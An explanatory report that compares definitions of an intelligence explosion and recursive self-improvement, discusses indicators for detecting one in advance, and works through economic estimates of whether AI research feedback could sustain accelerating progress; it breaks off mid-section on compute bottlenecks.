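# Defining an intelligence explosion and recognising its milestones in advance

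## What it would mean to see an intelligence explosion coming

An intelligence explosion is a proposed process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build better AI systems, so that AI progress speeds up sharply. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote about the idea in 1964. It has become a practical question because AI companies now give a growing share of the work of building AI to their own systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an acceleration that would compress years of advances into months or less. The group, which includes the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and senior scientists at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, regards the event as far from certain, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

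An intelligence explosion would come from a feedback loop in AI research, meaning all the research and engineering that goes into building better AI systems. Today that work depends on a few thousand people at the leading companies. A system that could do their work could run in as many copies as the hardware allows. Those copies would build a better system, and copies of that one would build the next. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations. Based on that estimate, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* compares the change to handing one family's work to a city the size of New York.

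Chan and colleagues make a rough estimate of how many AI researchers OpenAI's machines could run. The machines can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. In one set of research tests, AI systems produced on average about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's systems do. It also doesn't measure how much the researchers would achieve, and 20 million of them may well duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same machines.

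The loop can speed up progress in two ways. Suppose a developer releases a new generation every twelve months. If AI help cuts the wait to nine months and then to six, progress accelerates even when every generation improves on the last by the same amount. It also accelerates if the wait stays at twelve months but each improvement is bigger than the last. The difference matters most for extreme predictions. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero.

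Some writers go much further. They expect that after an intelligence explosion people would first live far longer, then goods would become so cheap that few would need to work for them, and finally thinking would grow without any effective limit. Chan and colleagues make a weaker claim, that an explosion could bring forward by years or decades the benefits that AI would eventually help to deliver anyway, such as medical cures.

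### How developers build AI systems

A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. It does this using a vast set of numbers, called weights, rather than rules written by hand. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as working code. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

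Compute means the computing hardware and operations available for training, running and experimenting on models. These uses compete, because a chip running an AI researcher cannot test that researcher's idea at the same time.

An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little human oversight. An AI system has to work as an agent to do research, because running an experiment means writing code, starting the run, noticing when it crashes, fixing the bug and starting again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but a model may have seen the questions during training, and high scores often overstate how useful a system is in ordinary work.

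A frontier developer is an organisation that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples, but the list can change as other organisations build more capable models.

Hardware progress gives developers more or better chips, while software progress gets more capability out of the chips they already have, through better training methods, data, code or organisation. Software can improve much faster, because better chips need factories that take years to build, whereas a developer can put an improved AI system to work on its own successor almost at once. For this reason, Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone. Software progress still has delays, since a single large training run can last three months or more.

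As of December 2026, the loop partly exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI help. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that human researchers remained in control of the work. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it. The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

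### Three meanings of "in advance"

Identifying an event in advance can mean writing down beforehand what would count as one, noticing it as it begins, or predicting its date. People who argue about whether anyone will see an intelligence explosion coming often have different tasks in mind. Winter influenza shows how much these three tasks differ.

Suppose a health agency announces in September that it will declare an epidemic in any week when doctors report more than 100 new cases per 100,000 people. The number is a little arbitrary, and 90 or 120 might have worked as well. The exact number matters less than the fact that the agency fixed it, and named the source of the data, before anyone knew how the winter would go. Doctors who disagree on other questions can then agree on whether the second week of January passed the threshold. Setting the threshold doesn't predict whether there will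 be an epidemic that year.

Detection is a different task. If weekly case counts are 20, 26, 34 and 44, cases are growing by about 30 per cent a week, and an epidemiologist who notices this in week four has detected the epidemic as it starts. At that rate the count will pass 100 in week eight, so early detection gives a month's warning. It also risks a false alarm, because a change in how many people get tested can make counts rise for a few weeks.

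A forecast comes earlier still. A modeller might say in October that cases will peak in the second week of February. That forecast can be wrong even if the threshold and the early detection both work perfectly.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the health agency's threshold comes from a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts. As Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* recounts, the survey described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, because AI has automated most research and development. Some 53 per cent of respondents gave this at least even odds. "Ten times" and "five years" are more precise than "sharply", but the wording names no measure of technological progress, so one observer could look back on the same five years and find a twelvefold speed-up while another found a threefold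 one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a precise criterion for an intelligence explosion remains future work. In the same paper, they ask policymakers to consider requiring companies to report data that would help detect its onset, which would mean collecting the data before choosing a threshold.

Without a criterion, nobody can show whether a milestone has been met. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes one prominent figure in the industry as saying, "We are in the Singularity", a popular name for the runaway phase of AI progress. The same article reports that the industry has not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. No measurement could settle whether the quoted claim is true, because the speaker did not say what observation would make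 it false. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore go on disagreeing about whether the milestone has arrived, whatever the evidence.

Small differences in wording cause similar problems. Axios describes full recursive self-improvement as AI repeatedly helping to build stronger successors with "minimal human guidance", while The Indian Express describes it as involving no human intervention. A system that built one successor after another while two engineers approved the computing budget would fit Axios's description but not The Indian Express's.

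An intelligence explosion could be obvious to a company's staff while governments and the public had little evidence of it, because most AI research happens inside a handful of companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this concentration makes it hard for outsiders to judge the rate of progress. Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive internal data but then redacted much of the resulting report, partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster.

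Forecasts of AI milestones vary a good deal in how testable they are. One of the better ones appears in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in May 2026 that a model might train its own successor from end to end "within a year or two", though not in 2026, and that this would be easier to demonstrate with a model below the frontier than with one at the frontier. The forecast names an event and a window, so readers can check it by the middle of 2028, although they may disagree about what counts as "end to end". It could also come true without an intelligence explosion, because one small model training another small model once would not show that progress is accelerating.

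### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator confirms the event only afterwards. With influenza, the amount of virus in sewage can rise before patients see a doctor. Hospital admissions rise later and deaths later still, so deaths are a poor warning, though they are a good record of how severe the flu season was.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI research. Its findings come from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It classes benchmarks as leading indicators, because a system can perform a task before any company relies on it to do so. Information about what happens inside the companies tends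 to lag. For example, a company might sideline its human researchers well before its hiring and firing changed. The company data deserve more trust, though, because they describe real use, which benchmarks reflect only loosely.

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is measured against. The share of a company's research that AI carries out lags behind what its AI systems can do. The same share might rise some months before AI progress accelerates, and years before a new drug appears.

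Delay also matters more as progress speeds up. If an indicator arrives six months late and AI progress has become ten times faster, it misses what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. Employment figures that are timely enough for an economist studying employment could therefore arrive too late to warn of an intelligence explosion.

Any claim that some AI measurement "leads" an intelligence explosion rests on a theory of how the explosion would work, because there is no record of earlier explosions to check it against. Epidemiologists can trust sewage samples as a leading indicator because they can compare them with what followed in earlier winters and learn how often the signal is wrong. With AI, nobody can say how often a given jump in benchmark scores comes before a runaway acceleration and how often it comes before a plateau.

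The workshop ran into this problem. Some participants expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, while others expected a slower rise and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could reconcile contrary evidence with its view. The frontier models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which suggested limited general intelligence to the second camp, but the first could blame poor software tools that would soon be fixed. Growth in the share of research tasks being automated was just as ambiguous, because it might mean that the loop was speeding up or only that the easy tasks were being automated first. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

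That was one group's judgement in mid-2025, before much of the present evidence existed, and better data may have narrowed the gap since. More data alone will not close it as long as both camps can decide what each result means after seeing it. If they had agreed in July 2025 on a test of computer use, a pass mark and a date in the summer of 2026, they would at least have settled the dispute over mouse and keyboard use by now.

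## The standard definitions and where they disagree

The best-known definitions of an intelligence explosion describe different events, and an AI company could meet one definition while plainly failing another. Anyone agreeing on a test in advance would therefore first have to choose a definition. One philosopher defines an intelligence explosion as a process that ends with machines as far above people as people are above mice. A group of economists defines it as growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen in months.

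### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's chain reaction

The term comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Quotations often drop this proviso, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

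This criterion is demanding. "All the intellectual activities" covers diplomacy and poetry as well as engineering, so a machine that outdid every living AI researcher but negotiated badly wouldn't qualify. The passage also gives no speed for the explosion. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine about its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, and explained in a note that the word meant far faster than any science had ever moved. This gives a rough speed, but for science as a whole rather than AI.

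Good's argument doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent more capable than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck blocks part of the loop.

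*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces one definition of recursive self-improvement to the 2001 and 2007 writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under this definition, self-improvement is recursive if it expands a system's capacity to improve, and not just its performance at some task. Getting better at translating Finnish would not count, but getting better at writing training code would, because that skill helps the model improve further.

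Zhang and colleagues also describe three levels of self-modification proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the first level, a program alters its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do. At the second, it gets better within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. At the third, it also improves its method of improvement. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third level. These levels suit single systems that rewrite themselves, but they have no obvious place for a company in which people and models build the next model together, which is how AI contributes to its own improvement today.

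Yudkowsky's later idea, set out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the extra thinking ability that a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates this with a nuclear pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down.

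Yudkowsky sketches three cases for AI:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain costs exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work bring 3 units of improvement, and improvement grows with the logarithm of work, then adding those 3 units to the next thousand brings 3.0013. Reinvestment achieves next to nothing.
- In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI speeds up the economy gradually, and no single system contributes more than a sliver of total progress.
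- In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the system can reinvest quickly, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

The middle case can still be fast enough that most people who lived through it would call it an explosion. Yudkowsky includes in this case a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double.

The pile also shows that k alone doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were emitted late, and Fermi's reaction needed them to keep going, so it took two minutes to double. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding delay is the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the loop takes. Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, and nobody has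 worked out what would correspond to the neutron in AI.

Yudkowsky insists that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic speed-up, but many of the clearest numerical thresholds belong to the economic thesis. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several. The economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as world output growing at 30 per cent a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Statisticians could check any of these from published accounts. But AI systems could improve rapidly inside a few companies while world output barely moved, and an economy could in principle grow at 30 per cent without any machine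 smarter than a person.

### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is Chalmers's superintelligence. The argument then runs:

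1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research would be a defeater.

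For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave intelligently. Critics have attacked every step, some by denying that a computer could reproduce human thought and others by denying that an emulation would have a mind. Chalmers sets the second objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

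The third premise, the intelligence explosion proper, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent, 25 generations multiply intelligence nearly elevenfold. The chain of shrinking gains that stalls at 21 per cent violates the thesis from its first step. So the dispute over Good's "unquestionably" is largely about whether the thesis holds, and for how long.

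Chalmers's time limits are much looser than the word "explosion" suggests. He reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, though he allows that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He was deliberately more cautious than Good, who had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, who in 1996 had predicted a singularity by 2021. Under Chalmers's limits, machines could take twenty years to get from AI+ to AI++ and the third premise would still be true. The condition about defeaters loosens the forecast further, because if governments banned the research and no superintelligence ever appeared, his argument could still be sound.

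Chalmers doesn't count speed of thought as intelligence, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, with no other change, is no more intelligent than before. He therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster processors. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the total approaches four years as the doublings continue. If each new machine were also 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers adds that physics rules this out as a literal prediction, though both might still go far beyond the human range.

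All of this assumes that the intelligence of people, machines and mice can be compared on a single scale. Chalmers acknowledges this assumption, which is a major one for anyone hoping to observe an intelligence explosion. In a reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers shortened the definition to a rapid increase to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. It combines a speed, a level of intelligence and a mechanism, without quantifying "rapid".

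### Definitions built around speed

More recent writers start from how AI companies work. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the refinements made after pre-training. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of chip designers such as NVIDIA and chip manufacturers such as TSMC. In the chip-production loop, robots do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

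The chip-technology loop is slower than the software loop but faster than building new factories, because it takes many months to get a new chip design into existing factories and produce a useful stock. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to come first and the other two to join later. If software alone is enough to make progress very fast and accelerating, Forethought calls the result a software intelligence explosion. If better chip designs are also needed, it is an AI-technology explosion, and if all three loops are needed, a full-stack one. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, the rough odds that progress would accelerate are 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent with chip technology added and 90 per cent with all three.

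These distinctions matter for detection because an explosion could still happen by another route if the software loop failed. Forethought describes a plausible full-stack explosion that begins at about the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress and eventually doubles AI capability within months, so observers would see nothing unusual in its early years. The criterion is loose, because it requires only that the loop make AI progress "very fast".

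Chan and colleagues tighten this into a ratio, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. That could mean a speed-up of just over two, if two years of advances take eleven months, or of 120, if ten years of advances take one month. They use a tenfold speed-up, at which a year of progress takes about five weeks, to estimate how fast an explosion could unfold, but they don't make ten the threshold. They also don't specify the baseline, so "would otherwise take" could mean without any AI help or at today's pace, which AI help has already raised. They leave a precise criterion to future work, and it would have to set both the threshold and the baseline.

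Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly academic economists, give the most exact definition. They define self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. The test compares growth rates at different levels of technology. Suppose a developer's software improves by 50 per cent a year. Once the software is twice as good, it must improve by more than 50 per cent a year with the same staff and chips. No leading company will freeze hiring and chip purchases to run this test, so in practice the answer has to come from a model of the feedback loop between AI systems and AI progress. In their first rough calibration, today's loop is below the threshold.

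Cunningham and colleagues distinguish acceleration from automation. "R&D automatability" means that AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. People might still keep their research jobs because of regulation or slow adoption. Automated research might also slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. They also warn that acceleration could stay "narrow", with AI rapidly improving at optimising AI research while its usefulness elsewhere lags.

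Under one definition, an intelligence explosion occurs only if AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This can't literally happen. Chan and colleagues point out that models with this property break down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. An observer could establish at most that real progress had followed such a model's curve for a while.

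Two papers from September 2026, each citing the other, define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues' test is self-sustaining acceleration, which Chan and colleagues say is necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense. It isn't sufficient, because a growth rate that rose only from 50 to 51 per cent with outside inputs fixed would pass that test without compressing years of progress into a much shorter time.

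### The many uses of "recursive self-improvement"

The definition of the related term "recursive self-improvement" is even less settled. In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill report that everyone takes it to involve feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvements, but people disagree about how much feedback is required. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any feedback at all. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that this has not happened yet.

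Recursive self-improvement began long ago on the first usage, but has not yet begun on Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology in human history could be described as contributing to its own improvement. Toolmakers, for example, have always used tools. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about what AI companies do and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under way.

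Even a single author can use both definitions. Jack Clark co-wrote Anthropic's, and Cunningham records that Clark, in his own newsletter the same month, distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found a similar problem in the technical literature. They surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that words such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for fundamentally different ambitions. For example, a model that revises its own answer and a system that conducts AI research are both, in some sense, improving themselves.

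AI development can also be fully autonomous without accelerating. If a system designed its successor unaided in twelve months, and the successor did the same in another twelve with the same proportional gain, Anthropic's definition would apply in full, but progress would not have accelerated. Cunningham and Whitfill decided to stop using the term in a technical sense and to ask instead how strong the feedback is.

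### One developer under every definition

An invented case illustrates the disagreements. For years, a developer called Larkfield has doubled its software quality (the capability it gets from a fixed amount of compute) every twelve months. Then AI takes over the coding and running of experiments, while people still choose the research questions. Software quality now doubles every six months for three years, without speeding up again. Outsiders can see all this, but not how many people Larkfield hired or how many chips it added.

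| Definition | Criterion | What it defines | Does Larkfield meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine far surpasses every human intellectual activity and can design better machines | A level, and a mechanism that follows from it | Nothing shows that it does |
| Yudkowsky, capacity to improve | Improvement raises the ability to improve further | A mechanism | Needs internal data |
| Yudkowsky, cognitive reinvestment | Returns far above 1, with fast reinvestment | A growth pattern | No |
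| Chalmers | Successive generations reach AI++ | A level, reached by a mechanism | Nothing shows that it does |
| Forethought | A feedback loop makes AI progress very fast | A mechanism and a rate | It has the loop; "very fast" is doubtful |
| Chan and colleagues | Years of advances arrive in months or less | A rate | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed | A growth pattern | Not after the jump; the jump itself needs internal data |
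| Cunningham and colleagues, intelligence explosion | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | A growth pattern | No |
| Recursive self-improvement, loosest use | AI contributes to better AI | A mechanism | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement, Anthropic | AI develops its successor fully autonomously | A mechanism | No |

Larkfield now makes two years of its old progress in twelve months, which fits "months or less" only on a strained reading. If the speed-up were twentyfold instead of twofold, five years of progress would take three months. Larkfield would then fit the wording that Chan and colleagues use, even though its pace was steady after the jump. Whether it also met their requirement of self-sustaining acceleration would depend on what happened during the jump.

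Private data are needed to interpret both the jump and the three steady years. If Larkfield bought twice as many chips in the month when AI took over the experiments, some of the jump may have nothing to do with AI. The steady years are ambiguous because the public record would look the same under two explanations. If staff and chips stayed constant, the steady pace would mean that growing help from AI was only making up for the rising difficulty of new ideas. If Larkfield kept adding chips, it might mean that the loop was already weakening and the extra chips were masking the decline.

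The same uncertainty affects the capacity to improve in Yudkowsky's definition, since an outsider can't tell whether each new model helps more than the last one did. Cunningham and colleagues would most like companies to publish how fast their internal algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Larkfield's speed hardly matters under Good's and Chalmers's definitions. Doubling every six months for three years makes its software 64 times as good, but that figure doesn't show whether its best system can outthink the cleverest human at everything, or even at one thing. Chalmers allows decades, so Larkfield might reach that level at a steady pace, without accelerating again.

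### No mention of long lives or plenty

None of these criteria refers to lifespan or the price of goods. Where the same texts mention such outcomes, they treat them as consequences. Among the problems Good expected were overpopulation, because machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment caused by cheap robots. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits, and human extinction among the dangers. Cunningham and colleagues give economic output its own equation, separate from the loop that improves AI, so in their framework AI capabilities can accelerate well before the economy does. The claim that an intelligence explosion will bring radical life extension and then post-scarcity therefore adds separate forecasts about medicine and production, and each needs its own evidence.

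Unbounded cognition is different because some of the definitions already include part of it. Chalmers's explosion ends in superintelligence, and Cunningham and colleagues define an explosion as machine capability growing without limit. By their definition, unbounded cognition could not come third, after long lives and cheap goods, because it would be part of the explosion.

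## When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Better AI systems add research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find. Whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra people or chips depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare the two with a standard equation in which, under full automation, the outcome depends on one number, the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Most published estimates put r slightly above 1, but their ranges are wide, and a plausible correction for scarce compute lowers several of the estimates to below 1.

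### Deriving the threshold

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists also use for innovation in other industries:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is software quality (capability from a fixed amount of compute).
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- E is effective research labour, whether people or machines supply it.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, for example because they duplicate one another's work.
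- β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of constant size sees its percentage growth rate halve each time A doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives that percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Under full automation it depends on A. Suppose every software improvement makes AI researchers cheaper to run. Software that is twice as good then runs twice as many of them on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Improvements might instead make each AI researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour would still rise in proportion to A, though they concede that this is questionable. Putting kA in place of E gives:

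(dA/dt)/A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. More practically, r is the number of times software quality doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research input.

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the pace of software progress. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, software is 512 times as good and improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, but Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually drop below 1 as AI nears computational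 and physical limits.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes nearly 14 months. Software still becomes 512 times as good, but this takes a little over six years.

Two cases with the same r can also progress at different speeds, because speed depends on the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both exponents in the first case were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though researchers can get in each other's way.

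Neither case includes the jump in speed when AI first takes over from human researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that this jump alone would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A developer could therefore see a large speed-up that later fades because r is below 1.

### Estimating r from the history of AI

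The most-used estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025), which compared research inputs with software progress in three areas of AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. For example, if the number of papers doubles every two years and software quality doubles every year, each doubling of input brings two doublings of output, so r is about 2.

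Their central values run from about 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two of them alongside other published figures, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho.

| Area | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
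| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Ho and Whitfill | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI software generally, adjusted for compute limits and smarter AI | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Only the language-model range is entirely above 1. The chess figure deserves more attention than it usually gets, because chess programs have had numerical ratings for decades. In the other areas, Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of progress and had to assume it was constant.

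Counting papers is a crude way to measure labour. Language models rely on residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers excludes that research. Adding every vision paper would overcount, since most have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show research input growing more slowly, which would raise r.

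Another estimate measures research input by OpenAI's own staff and computing budget since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. With compute weighted at two thirds of research spending, those figures give an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of research input therefore moves the central estimate for language models from nearly 2 to just under 1.

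Another problem is that software and compute grew together throughout the period. If an innovation works well only at large scale, its gains look like software progress even though they depended on bigger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. They expect this to bias r upward, since compute would stay roughly constant in a software-only explosion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain may come from a few such scale-dependent changes, or from better data, rather than from a steady supply of new algorithms.

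Cunningham and colleagues show how severe this could be with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If software quality and compute are both 10, capability is 100. Raising software quality to 1,000 without adding compute leaves capability at 100. They also give a reason for optimism about progress on fixed compute. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger, and a developer with a fixed supply might look for different methods and find them.

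Some omissions can instead make the feedback loop look weaker than it is. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training. They also count a more capable AI researcher as some number of weaker ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can match a brilliant one. If so, capability gains matter more than the equation implies.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

The derivation of r left out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A company could have a million AI researchers but only enough chips to test a hundred ideas a week. The extra researchers might choose better ideas or design smaller experiments that are just as informative, but they might also spend most of the week waiting for chips.

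Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the difference with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It measures how easily labour can take the place of compute in research, and the condition for an explosion changes with it:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that r only has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, scarce compute slows research without stopping it. When compute carries two thirds of the weight, r has to exceed 3.
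- If σ is below 1, compute eventually sets a ceiling on useful research effort. Progress can then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill apply the middle condition to their own results by dividing all their estimates by three, which lowers the language-model figure to 0.63 and the other two to about 0.4. Anyone who quotes their original range of 1.2 to 1.9 as evidence for an explosion should also quote this adjustment.

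To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that, because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, it would suggest that compute and researchers can replace each other if companies responded by using far more compute per employee.

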